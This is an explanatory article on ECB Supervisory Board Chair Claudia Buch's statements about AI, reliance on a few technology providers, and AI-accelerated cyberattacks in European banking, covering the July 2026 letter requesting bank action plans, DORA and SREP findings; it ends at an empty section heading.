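# Claudia Buch on AI, third-party dependence and operational resilience in European banking

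## Claudia Buch's role and public statements on AI in banks

Claudia Buch is a German economist who chairs the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. She took the post in January 2024, after almost ten years as Vice-President of the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. In a speech that March, she mentioned artificial intelligence in passing. By autumn 2026, the ECB was collecting a written plan from every bank it supervised for dealing with the risks of the most capable AI models.

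Buch is mainly concerned here with banks as users and targets of AI. A bank may rely on software it did not build and cannot repair, and criminals can use AI to attack its systems.

Statements about AI in banks need careful attribution. Buch's speeches are her own words, but the ECB also issues documents in the Chair's name that set out the institution's position. Other senior ECB officials also discuss AI in banks, using much the same vocabulary. For example, the warnings in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) come from ECB President Christine Lagarde, not Buch.

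### What the Chair can and cannot require

The ECB has supervised the large banks directly since 2014. Each is a "significant institution", usually because it has more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities supervise the smaller banks. Each significant institution has its own Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national staff, which is responsible for supervising it and is its main point of contact. In the annual Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), supervisors assess each bank's risks and its controls over them, as Buch explained in *Evidence-based supervision* (2025).

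The Supervisory Board consists of the Chair, a Vice-Chair, several ECB representatives and a supervisor from each participating country. It plans the supervisory work and drafts the decisions that bind individual banks. Under Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013, the law that gave the ECB its supervisory job, each draft goes to the Governing Council, the ECB's top decision-making body, and takes effect unless the Council objects within a period of at most ten working days. As Chair, Buch has one vote on the Board and breaks ties, so it is nearly always wrong to say that she has ordered banks to do something.

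The Chair's speeches are not binding, but banks pay attention to them because she chairs the body that will draft the next decision on their capital.

The law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats* describes the ECB's letter of 7 July 2026 as a request for action plans, although its title uses the word "requires". Both words are partly accurate. A letter of this kind creates no new legal duty, but supervisors read the replies, and a bank that sends a thin plan can expect the matter to come up again in its SREP.

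Only a formal decision by the ECB is binding on a bank. The ECB can use one to make the bank hold more capital or fix its risk controls, or to restrict its business if necessary. It can fine a bank that disobeys. The bank can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which it cannot do with a speech. Buch has described the range of supervisory action as running "from moral suasion to legally binding decisions", and the statements on AI below are all at or near the moral suasion end.

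### Operational resilience, outside providers and DORA

Operational resilience is a bank's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them quickly, when systems fail or come under attack. It differs from financial resilience, which means having enough capital and cash to absorb losses. A bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to process payments if its systems fail.

Supervisors can test banks' cyber resilience to some extent. In 2024 the ECB ran a stress test on 109 banks, 28 of which it examined more closely, to see how well they would respond to and recover from a severe but plausible cyber incident. According to a speech the ECB published in June 2026, the banks had response and recovery frameworks, though some needed work, and had since remedied almost three-quarters of the findings.

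A third-party provider is an outside company that supplies a bank with services such as cloud computing, software or AI models. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how financial firms manage risks from information and communication technology (ICT), meaning their computer systems and services. It also gives EU authorities direct oversight of ICT providers they designate as critical to the financial sector.

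### How many banks use AI, and for what

More than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI. Buch gave these figures in Amsterdam on 22 September 2026, in a keynote to the Foreign Bankers' Association of the Netherlands that the ECB published as *Digital innovation* (2026). Both figures also appear in a footnote to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper in the Chair's name for a meeting on 9 November with the Eurogroup, the euro area's finance ministers.

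The 85% figure from September, which covers generative AI alone, is easily confused with an older one for AI of any kind. In a speech the ECB published in February 2026, Pedro Machado of ECB Banking Supervision said that more than 85% of large banks used some form of AI, based on the ECB's annual data collection on innovative technologies. The consultancy iason summarises his remarks in its digest, *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). The Brussels Times reports "nearly nine in ten" for generative AI, which is either rounded up or based on a slightly different count.

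The ECB overview mentions that banks use AI for fraud detection, credit assessment, document analysis and customer services. Machado's examples, in iason's summary, also include IT operations and legal analysis. Machado thought the spread of uses mattered more than their number, because supervisors need to know where a bank uses AI and how deeply the bank has built it into its operations.

The same warning applies to the headline percentages, which count banks using AI, however much they depend on it. A bank whose lawyers use a chatbot to summarise contracts counts the same as one whose fraud checks stop when the model stops. The lawyers can go back to reading the contracts themselves, but losing the fraud checks is an operational resilience problem. An adoption rate of 90% doesn't show how many banks have that problem.

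### How the statements changed

Buch came to the subject through competition between banks. While still at the Bundesbank, she told a seminar in Kuala Lumpur that digital innovation could significantly change the competitive structure of banking markets (Buch, 2019, *Digitalization, competition, and financial stability*).

Buch showed the same interest in her address of 22 March 2024, which she gave as Chair at a Bundesbank symposium that was also a farewell. Buch (2024), in *Digital Finance*, asked whether digitalisation changes the trade-off between risk and resilience, a question with no known answer. More competition reduces margins, which may lead banks to seek riskier returns. Weak competition leaves banks with comfortable profits to protect, which should make them careful. But banks with market power can also charge higher interest, which may lead borrowers to take on riskier projects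 and so make the banks' loans riskier. The studies that Buch cited find that the outcome depends on the type of risk and the bank's business model.

Later in that speech, Buch discussed cyberattacks and outside providers in a paragraph on how digitalisation affects risk, with one sentence on DORA. She did not devote a passage to AI, but she already warned that dependence on a limited number of technology providers for critical services could create "significant systemic risks" if one of them failed. Her concern about providers therefore predates her concern about AI and did not arise from it.

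Buch also said in March 2024 that banking rules are technologically neutral by design, because supervisors do not know better than the market which technology works best. They still have to understand how a technology affects risk. On that view it would be odd for the ECB to give banks a list of approved AI models, and the 2026 overview accordingly concentrates on banks' defences and planning.

Buch (2025) gave little warning about AI in banks in *Financial stability, supervision and regulation*, her September 2025 speech to the Innovation Summit of the Bank for International Settlements. She said AI was "likely to accelerate these trends even further", referring to digital innovation and new business models in finance. After that, she discussed AI almost entirely as a tool for supervisors. The ECB has a program called Athena that retrieves information for day-to-day supervision, and a cloud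 platform, the Virtual Lab, where supervisors share and develop code. Buch also suggested that researchers could use a chatbot to query a library of studies on bank regulation.

The part of that speech with more bearing on later events was Buch's argument against "lighter-touch" oversight, which did not concern AI. Buch argued that people extrapolate from the recent past and underestimate the weaknesses that have built up in the meantime, and took the same position again in December 2025. Someone who holds this view will see a new technology as a reason for banks to spend more on resilience, and will be hard to persuade that it is a reason to relax the rules. Buch is not hostile to AI, and the ECB is a keen user of it.

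Buch's tone sharpened in the summer of 2026. On 2 July she gave the introductory statement at a hearing of the European Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs. The same day, the Slovak news site HN24 published an agency report, *ECB varuje banky pred rizikami súvisiacimi s umelou inteligenciou* (2026) ("ECB warns banks about risks connected with artificial intelligence"), in which Buch, as chair of the Supervisory Board, warns that sophisticated language models can lead to faster and more dangerous attacks. This is a second-hand paraphrase, but it is consistent with the letter sent to banks five days later.

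By the autumn, the ECB was presenting the benefits and risks of digital innovation together. The full title of the Amsterdam speech asks whether digital innovation is a "hindrance or booster for banks' business models". The November overview, which is the ECB's text and not a transcript of Buch, opens by describing digital innovation, and AI in particular, as a key driver of banks' competitiveness and a potential risk to financial stability. It then discusses frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, which make it quicker and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in IT systems. It also says that outsourcing lets banks work more efficiently but makes them more dependent on others. The ECB had asked for the banks' action plans by the end of October and was assessing them when it wrote the overview.

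The list of concerns has hardly grown since the March 2024 speech, which mentioned both cyberattacks and dependence on providers in the middle of a discussion of competition. The ECB now asks banks to submit documents on these risks by a deadline, and says this is urgent because of what frontier models can do for attackers.

### Lending to AI companies is a smaller matter

AI could also hurt banks that lend to AI companies if those companies fail to repay. In the overview, the ECB calls significant banks' role in directly funding the AI supply chain relatively minor. It estimates AI-related lending at about €62 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.2% of the total that euro area banks have committed to companies.

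The ECB's €62 billion estimate is rough. It adds up lending to firms in certain industry categories, including data centres, semiconductors and software development. It omits data centres classified as real estate, as well as indirect lending such as loans through special purpose vehicles, the separate companies that investors set up to hold a single project. These omissions lower the figure, but it probably also includes lending to many software companies that have nothing to do with AI, because industry codes do not distinguish them from those that do. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be less than 2.5% of banks' corporate commitments.

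The financial risk also extends beyond direct loans. The ECB notes that AI-related firms are taking on more debt, and that trouble at those firms or in private credit (lending by funds and other non-banks) could eventually spill over to banks, which have close ties to non-bank lenders. It adds that European banks "would not be immune".

Lending to AI companies accounts for just over 1% of banks' corporate commitments, while more than 90% of banks use AI. These figures measure different things, but they help explain why the ECB's request to banks about frontier models concerned their IT defences and suppliers. A bank that lends nothing to AI companies is still exposed to an outage at the firm that hosts its fraud checks.

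## How reliance on a few technology providers puts banks at risk

Banks outsource because a specialist can usually run a computer system more cheaply than they can, and often better. In its November overview, the ECB notes that handing key activities to "external providers of digital services" brings efficiency gains but also "increases operational dependencies". A bank with such a dependency cannot deliver one of its own services unless another company's systems are working.

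Refusing outside technology is also risky, because a bank that builds everything itself may fall behind rivals that don't. In *Global banking, global risks*, Buch (2025) again named digital innovation as a force changing competition between banks.

A bank sees the savings from outsourcing in its accounts every quarter but sees no loss from depending on a provider until that provider fails, so it can easily become too dependent. It also has little reason to care how many competitors use the same provider. Supervisors do care because of concentration risk, the danger that many banks, or many functions of one bank, depend on the same provider and fail together.

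The overview's sentence on outsourcing is about digital providers in general, as was Buch's March 2024 warning about "technology providers". Her argument therefore covers AI companies, but the more specific statements about them come from elsewhere in the ECB, mainly from two research articles in the November 2026 edition of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), a twice-yearly report on risks to the financial system. ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote the report's foreword, which warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". It would be a stretch to attribute the researchers' claims about AI models to Buch.

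### One AI service and the companies behind it

Suppose a bank uses AI to read the payslips, tax returns and company accounts that come with loan applications (this example is not Buch's). The bank licenses the tool from a software vendor. The vendor has not built a language model, so whenever a loan officer uploads a file, its software sends the text to a model provider with instructions on what to extract. The model provider runs its model in a cloud company's data centre. The bank has probably signed a contract only with the vendor.

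If the vendor has an outage, loan officers have to read the files themselves and applications pile up. A breach is worse, because the vendor may hold copies of customers' tax returns, and an attacker can hide malicious code in the next software update, which the bank will then install. The NotPetya malware spread this way in 2017, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. A price rise is easier to deal with, since the bank can pay it or look for another vendor when the contract ends. If the vendor goes bankrupt or drops the product, the bank faces some difficult months but can probably find a replacement.

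The model provider supplies many vendors. An outage at the provider stops the loan tool even though the vendor's own systems are fine, and it may also stop the complaints software the bank bought from another vendor. A breach could expose documents from every bank whose vendors send text to that provider. If the provider raises its prices, the vendor may pass on the increase or switch to a cheaper model, which will make different mistakes. The provider can also withdraw access by retiring the version the bank tested, changing its terms of use, or no longer serving certain customers or countries.

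If the model, the vendor's software and some of the bank's own systems all run on the same cloud, one outage can take them all down, along with the backup if the bank keeps it there. A serious breach could reach data from all of them. If the provider raises its prices, the bank can't easily leave, because moving a large system to another cloud is slow and expensive. A complete withdrawal of service is probably the least likely of these events but would do the most damage. In a supervision speech of 18 November 2025, the ECB (2025) warned that banks depend on a handful of cloud companies, including for some critical functions that are "difficult or impossible to replace". An incident at a supplier can then spread to banks that were not themselves attacked.

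Every company in the chain adds a chance of failure. If the vendor, the model provider and the cloud host each have an independent 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year, the chance that at least one of them interrupts the loan tool is 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3%, though the bank might have looked into only the vendor's 1%.

Banks also have fewer alternatives further down the supply chain. The business publication Raconteur reports that the Bank of England's AI Consortium, where UK financial leaders discuss the technology, concluded that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing power. If that is right, banks cannot fix the problem by choosing providers more carefully.

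### Why a model is hard to replace

Raconteur also argues that once banks build a model into core workflows, replacing its provider is far harder than replacing traditional software. A bank can check a new program for calculating interest against the old one because each loan has one right answer. Two language models given the same instructions will often produce different answers without either being plainly wrong. Instructions the vendor tuned for one model may also work badly with another.

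The bank in the example would have to measure the new model's error rate on its own loan files and check whether the model treats some applicants differently. Staff would also have to learn the new model's typical mistakes. Meanwhile, the bank may not be able to return quickly to manual review, because the people who used to read company accounts may have moved to other jobs.

The usual example of lost access is Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills that the American company Anthropic released in April 2026, at first to a limited set of users. The British government's AI adviser called UK banks' restricted access a wake-up call, Raconteur reports. The episode is good evidence that a foreign company's decision can leave banks without a tool they want for their defence. It is weaker evidence for the risk that a loan department would be hurt by losing a model it already uses, because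 banks that never had Mythos had no services that depended on it.

A bank's exposure to a provider withdrawing an AI model depends partly on how the bank accesses the model. "Decoding the cyber-AI nexus", a *Financial Stability Review* article by Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus, Guido Pistorius and Jonas Wendelborn, compares US and Chinese models on access. US models are typically available only through their vendors, whereas Chinese models generally cost much less and users can often download and modify them, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

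A model provider cannot switch off a copy that a bank has already downloaded. But the bank needs hardware to run it on, and if it rents that hardware from the same cloud company as before, it still depends on that company. It would also have to make sure the model is secure. The ECB researchers found that Chinese models tend to catch up with American ones within months, but that only the most advanced models can handle the harder cybersecurity tests. A somewhat older model would probably be good enough for reading payslips, but loss of access is harder to make up for where a bank needs the best model available, most obviously in cyber defence.

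### Ten banks and one provider

A hypothetical example, not taken from Buch, illustrates the effect of sharing a provider. Ten banks each face a 1% chance per year that their technology provider has a serious outage. In the first case, each bank has its own provider and the providers fail independently. In the second, all ten banks share one provider.

With separate providers, the chance that exactly five of the ten banks have an outage in the same year is 252 (the number of ways to pick five banks out of ten) × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵. Adding the much smaller chances for six to ten banks gives about 0.000000024, or roughly 1 in 40 million.

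| | Ten separate providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks with an outage in a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank has an outage | about 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more banks have an outage | about 1 in 40 million | 1% |

The average number of outages is the same whether or not the banks share a provider. With a shared provider, however, all ten banks have an outage together about once a century, and none has one in the other years. If anything, the table understates the difference, because five separate outages in one year would probably not happen in the same week.

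When one bank's payment system fails, many of its customers can use an account or card from another bank, and shops keep trading. If ten banks rely on the same provider and their payment systems fail together, customers have far fewer alternatives. In May 2025 the ECB named substitutability, the correlation of risks and interconnectedness among the factors that determine whether a cyberattack threatens financial stability. When many banks share a provider, their risks are correlated and substitutes are harder to find, almost by definition.

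Sharing one provider also looks safer from day to day, because decades may pass without an incident. When banks use separate providers, some bank is in trouble about one year in ten, which regularly reminds everyone that providers fail. Buch was speaking of regulation when she warned against extrapolating from the recent past, but her warning applies here too.

Real banking systems lie somewhere between the two columns, and it is hard to tell where. Ten banks may look diversified because they buy from ten vendors, even though all ten vendors send their text to the same model provider. The other *Financial Stability Review* article, on AI adoption in finance and the wider economy, found that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).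 A fraud team at one bank and a lending team at another may not know that they depend on the same technology.

Banks can also run into trouble at the same time while all their systems are working normally. Firms that rely on similar AI models may react in the same way to the same event, according to The Brussels Times' report of Lagarde's speech. A backup data centre does not reduce this risk, because it would run the same model.

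### What the incident data show

About one in five cyber incidents affecting euro area banks began at a third-party provider, according to "Decoding the cyber-AI nexus", which the ECB released on 16 November 2026 (reported in EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026). Most of the major incidents had limited impact, and malicious actions caused a relatively small share of them. No cyber incident has yet become systemic in euro area banking.

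It is not entirely clear whether the one-in-five figure covers all cyber incidents or only major ones. EconoTimes applies it to cyber incidents generally, but says the article's chart of root causes covers only major incidents, from the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. The chart uses data that authorities collect under DORA, plus the ECB's own calculations. DORA requires financial firms to report major ICT incidents, not every small fault, so if the figure comes from the same data, it also covers only major incidents.

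EU regulators' first annual report under DORA gives a higher figure, attributing a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). By either figure, most incidents did not start at a provider. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because DORA also applies to insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, while the ECB's figure is for euro area banks. The regulators' report also came out in June 2026, so it cannot include the summer months in the ECB's chart.

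The share of incidents caused by providers is also a poor measure of how dangerous outsourcing is. If providers ran half of banks' systems and caused a fifth of the incidents, outsourced systems would be failing less often than the ones banks run themselves. The same fifth would mean they fail more often if providers ran only a tenth of the systems. The share also depends on whether an outage that hits twenty banks counts as one incident or twenty. The figure does show that provider failures happen regularly, and that they can happen without an attack.

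There is less evidence on concentration. The ECB finds that banks place much of their ICT outsourcing with a few major providers outside the EU, and that an incident at one of them could affect large parts of the euro area banking system. EconoTimes' account does not give the number of these providers or their market shares. The finding also covers all ICT outsourcing, so it does not show how many banks depend on any particular AI model. The ECB article on AI adoption refers to a concentrated group of AI model and cloud providers and calls for better data on AI use.

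A provider's location affects the risk that a bank will lose access to its services, though it has little to do with how often its servers fail. A foreign government can order a company to stop serving certain customers, and a European bank would then have to challenge the order under that country's law or wait for a diplomatic solution. A second provider from the same country would help little, since the same order could bind both.

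### Large providers may be safer

Still, a big technology company probably protects its systems better than a bank protects its own ageing ones. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's researchers acknowledge in their article that large providers may have privileged access to frontier AI models and the expertise to use them to protect themselves and their clients. A bank that moved everything back in-house might well have more outages.

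Large providers may still maintain their software poorly. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Patching means repairing known flaws in software, and an unrepaired flaw in a shared product affects every bank that uses it. In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, included common exposures through critical third-party providers among its concerns about frontier models in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

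A large shared provider can be more reliable than separate ones and still make it more likely that many banks have an outage at once. Suppose the shared provider in the ten-bank example is five times as reliable as the separate ones, with a 0.2% yearly chance of an outage. The expected number of banks with an outage falls from 0.1 to 0.02, which is a gain for customers. But the chance that all ten have an outage at once is still 1 in 500, while with separate providers the chance of five or more doing so is 1 in 40 million. Sharing is better unless an outage does more than five times as much harm per bank when it hits all ten at once. The loss of a loan tool surely wouldn't do that much more harm, but a payments outage might, particularly if it lasts for days.

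The ECB's overview does not address this argument in its passage on outsourcing, which weighs dependency against efficiency but does not mention security. Buch's March 2024 warning does not settle it either, because a provider can be very reliable and still be a source of systemic risk. Neither statement advises banks to stop outsourcing.

The standard remedy is to use several providers, but this is expensive. A bank with two providers has to negotiate two contracts, test two models and keep staff who understand both. It also sends customer data to two places, which gives attackers another way in. If each provider has an independent 1% chance of an outage in a given year, the chance that both have one that year is 1 in 10,000. The bank gets this benefit only if the providers are independent and it can switch between them quickly. If both run their models on the same cloud, the bank may double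 its paperwork without becoming much safer.

For most uses of AI, a second provider is probably not worth the money. A bank could reserve it for the few services that customers cannot do without, and keep a manual procedure or a simpler downloaded model for the rest. To do this, it has to know which services those are and which companies they depend on. The ECB's July letter asks banks to verify that their management of third-party risk is fit for purpose, according to *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call*, a page by the consultancy Capco.

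A single bank cannot see which providers its competitors use, so reducing the risk requires some collective work. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's researchers suggest mapping ICT supply chains to find common exposures, drawing up joint contingency plans and running regular tests. They also suggest that the public hold enough cash.

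## Faster cyberattacks and the July 2026 letter to banks

In a letter dated 7 July 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told the chief executives of all significant institutions that new AI models can find software flaws and write working attacks on them "at unprecedented speed". She asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. She signed the letter as Chair and wrote in the ECB's name throughout.

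### Why banks have less time to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. When a software company learns of a vulnerability, it writes a patch, and every bank that runs the software has to test and install it. Banks could take some time over this because attackers were slow too. Until very recently, a sophisticated attack often took weeks or months of trial and error, as Frank Elderson, the Supervisory Board's Vice-Chair, said in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), a speech at an investor conference in Zurich on 3 June.

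Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was fixed, then target banks that have not yet installed the patch. Elderson said that tools like Anthropic's Mythos can do this analysis at unprecedented speed. They can also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

As an illustration, suppose a bank needs 20 days to test and install a patch. If attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an exploit, the bank finishes 10 days before they do. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the bank is exposed for 18 days, even though it patches as quickly as before.

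Banks also have more patches to install. In April 2026 Mythos revealed thousands of security flaws, many of them unnoticed for years, according to Computer Weekly's *European Central Bank demands AI security 'action plan'* (2026). Even when a software company finds its own flaws before attackers do, its customers still have to install the patches. If a bank's staff can handle 100 patches a month and the number arriving rises from 90 to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a month. After six months it reaches 300 patches, or three months' work. If the bank installed patches in order of arrival, a new critical one would wait three months, so the bank has to decide which ones matter most.

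Faster patching does not help against a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before any patch exists. A bank then depends on its other defences to limit the damage.

There is less evidence that attackers have already used these abilities against banks. Elderson mentioned criminals who used AI-generated identities to create thousands of fake customers and obtain loans, but this was fraud rather than an attack on software. The number of cyber incidents that banks reported to the ECB rose sharply up to the end of 2024, well before Mythos. The 2025 figures are not directly comparable because DORA changed the reporting thresholds. Elderson also said that no incident had yet threatened the viability of a major bank. The case for urgency therefore rests more on what the models can do than on losses they have caused banks.

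### An old risk that arrives faster

Buch wrote that the developments "do not introduce entirely new risks" but "significantly amplify the speed and scale" at which risks materialise. She described a long-term shift that does not depend on any single tool, and she did not name any AI model.

Unpatched software and forgotten servers were dangerous before language models existed. If AI mainly makes them more dangerous, banks already know most of the remedies and have put some of them off. The ECB therefore wants banks to deal "without delay" with weaknesses its supervisors have already found, since these "may become increasingly material".

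The same day, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) used stronger language, calling frontier models a "paradigm shift for cybersecurity" in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the press release for a warning it had adopted on 25 June. It had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. Unlike Buch, the ESRB forecast that the models would favour attackers in the short to medium term, but eventually strengthen defences.

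The two positions are partly compatible. An attack can become far cheaper and still get in through the same unpatched server. But the ESRB also believes that the models can carry out full-scale cyberattacks autonomously, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). Buch mentioned only finding flaws and producing exploits. If autonomous attacks become common, speeding up existing defences may not be enough. Even a bank with good analysts could lose control of a system overnight if they review security alerts only in the morning.

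The ESRB also addressed a different audience, calling on the EU to build up its own capacity and expertise. It wanted AI providers, software companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software to take part in the response, and welcomed the ECB's letter as part of that response.

Elderson had announced the letter five weeks earlier, a week after the ECB brought banks together to discuss frontier models. He called the new tools "a structural shift in the economics of cyber risk" and said the cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities could fall "possibly by orders of magnitude". Neither phrase is in Buch's letter.

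Press reports have blurred some of these differences:

- Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences* puts the word "collapse" in a headline about the ECB, though the article itself attributes that warning to the ESRB. Buch did not use the word.
- Computer Weekly quotes the letter mostly accurately, but drops the "may" from Buch's sentence about unresolved weaknesses, which turns a possibility into a fact.
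- Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) refers to "Mythos-class AI models", which is the law firm's description.
- Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, was writing on 29 May and cannot have been reporting on the letter at all.

### What the ECB wants in the plans

Each plan has to set out concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable. In an annex, the ECB lists six areas the plan should cover and suggests actions in each "for consideration". A bank therefore has to address patching, for example, but can argue that a particular suggestion does not suit it.

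The most urgent work is to protect systems that an attacker can reach from the internet, including cloud systems and the connections that suppliers use to log in. A bank first needs a complete list of what it runs, down to the open-source components inside other companies' products. This is hard to compile at a bank that has grown through mergers. The ECB also wants banks to prepare for more frequent patching, have enough staff for it, and watch their logs and network traffic more closely for signs of a break-in.

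Patching quickly can itself cause outages. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Elderson used the episode to show how a technology failure can disrupt financial firms. A bank that installs every update within hours, without testing, risks a similar failure. Buch asks for rapid repairs "while maintaining operational stability", but leaves banks to choose between speed and stability when they conflict. It would be sensible to patch a public login page the same day and to spend longer testing a change to the system that records customers' balances.

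The ECB also encourages banks to use AI for defence, for instance to scan their own systems for flaws, provided they assess the risks first and keep people in charge. TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reports that eurozone banks did not have access to certain restricted versions of the most powerful models. Most of what the ECB asks for, such as the inventory of systems, needs no frontier model. Asking banks to keep up with attackers without the best tools seems more unfair for scanning, where a bank with a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a better one can find.

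The longer-term measures start from the assumption that some attackers will get in. A bank can divide its network into segments so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot move freely to the others. It can also require every user and device to prove its identity repeatedly, even inside the network, an approach known as zero trust. These two measures are the main protection against zero-days. The ECB wants banks to replace systems that their makers no longer support, or to put extra controls around those they cannot replace.

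Recovery matters for the same reason. In 2023 ransomware hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets, and disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds. Elderson recounted that the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. The workaround helped, but a bank can't count on improvising one when several banks are attacked at once. The annex suggests testing backups regularly and running exercises that simulate fast, high-volume attacks and the loss of a cloud service.

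Buch puts the responsibility on banks' management bodies, which may have to revisit budgets and the level of ICT risk they accept. The annex also mentions "origination policies", a bank's rules for deciding whom to lend to. The ECB does not explain why, but a borrower that a cyberattack could put out of business is presumably now a worse credit risk.

### Banks answer for their suppliers

Buch states in the annex that banks remain "fully accountable for" the risks of the ICT services they outsource. If an attacker gets in through a supplier's unpatched server, the bank still has to answer to its supervisors.

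The ECB expects banks to understand how prepared their suppliers are for a faster flow of vulnerabilities and patches. It also wants arrangements for rapid repairs written into contracts and service level agreements, which set the standard of service a supplier must meet. For example, a contract might require the supplier to install critical patches within 48 hours and tell the bank if it misses the deadline.

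Making the bank accountable gives it a reason to choose suppliers carefully and pay for good security. But a bank cannot make a supplier patch its software. A medium-sized bank has little bargaining power with a global cloud company, and it may have no contract with the volunteers who maintain an open-source component. Even a supplier that agrees to a 48-hour deadline can miss it, and compensation paid months later does not prevent a payment system outage.

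Buch does not address this imbalance, though the wording partly allows for it. A bank can find out whether a supplier is prepared even if it can't make the supplier improve. If the supplier is unprepared, the bank can restrict its access to the bank's network, put extra controls around the product or start looking for a replacement. These measures help little when the supplier runs the bank's core systems and no competitor could take over quickly. The ESRB's appeal to software companies and open-source maintainers is aimed at the right people, but neither it nor the ECB's letter binds them. Under DORA, the EU directly oversees only the ICT providers that it designates as critical.

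### Deadlines, relief and the review

Banks had 116 days, including the August holidays, to produce a plan. That was a short time for a large bank to list all its systems and question hundreds of suppliers. The October deadline applied only to the plan, and Buch wanted banks to take "immediate and proactive measures" in the meantime. This weakens the opposite criticism, that 116 days was too long given the ESRB's warning, which Central Banking sums up as response times shrinking from days to minutes.

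In return, the ECB gave banks some relief from other work. It moved the deadline for its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, and said it would consider changes to on-site inspections and other reviews case by case. Some banks may also get more time to fix older weaknesses outside the focus areas if the repairs would need the same ICT staff. This is reasonable, since filling in the questionnaire often takes time from the staff who work on reducing the risk. But supervisors will get their annual data on IT risk five months later than planned, at a time when they think the risk is rising.

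Banks are making similar choices. The British bank HSBC is postponing nonmandatory system changes to focus on cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026).

The pressure on banks comes from supervisors' follow-up, because the letter is not binding and Buch did not threaten any sanctions. Each bank's Joint Supervisory Team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. The ECB also compares plans across banks to find trends and common difficulties, and will share its conclusions with the banks. Letting banks propose their own timetables is a weakness. A bank could meet the October deadline with a plan to replace its oldest systems in 2032, and it would be up to the supervisory team to object.

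On 7 December, more than five weeks after the deadline, Buch said the assessment was still under way and the ECB planned to share its findings with the banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

Smaller banks did not receive the letter. A&O Shearman expects Germany's BaFin and other national supervisors to make similar demands of them. These banks may find the demands harder to meet, because a good security team costs them more relative to their size.

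### How ready the banks are

The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test measured the right ability, but the ECB designed it before models like Mythos existed, so it cannot show whether a bank could cope with several attacks in quick succession. By June 2026, banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings. The rest may be the hardest to fix, since banks tend to do the easy repairs first. Buch's letter says banks should now address weaknesses identified by the stress test and other sources.

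The 2026 SREP covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). The ECB published the results on 19 November. The next day, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported on Risk.net that supervisors had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three-quarters of them poor scores.

If the 92% refers to all 108 banks, about 99 of them had deficiencies. Walker's headline ties the deficiencies to cyber and ICT risk, but neither it nor the summary line defines a deficiency. The figure most likely counts banks with at least one shortcoming. A bank with one overdue software update would then count the same as a bank that could not restore its payment system. The figure measures how widespread the problems are, not how serious, so it does not mean that 92% of banks would not withstand an attack.

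The figure for poor scores is more worrying, though it is unlikely to describe banks' overall SREP scores. In the 2025 SREP only about a quarter of banks had an overall score of 3 or 4, the weakest categories, according to Forvis Mazars' *ECB supervisory priorities 2026-2028*. A jump to three-quarters in one year would mean a collapse in the quality of European banks, and the ECB (2026) would hardly have kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 after that. The scores are probably those for operational and ICT risk alone. (They also have nothing to do with the three-quarters of stress-test findings that banks have fixed, which is an easy mistake to make.)

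Operational and ICT risk was again the weakest component of the SREP in 2025, with shortcomings in cybersecurity, outsourcing and business continuity, according to Management Solutions' *Supervisory Priorities for 2026*. That supports Buch's point that AI amplifies existing risks. It also makes her request harder to meet, because banks that have struggled for years to fix these weaknesses now have to fix them faster.

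## What DORA lets supervisors do about technology providers

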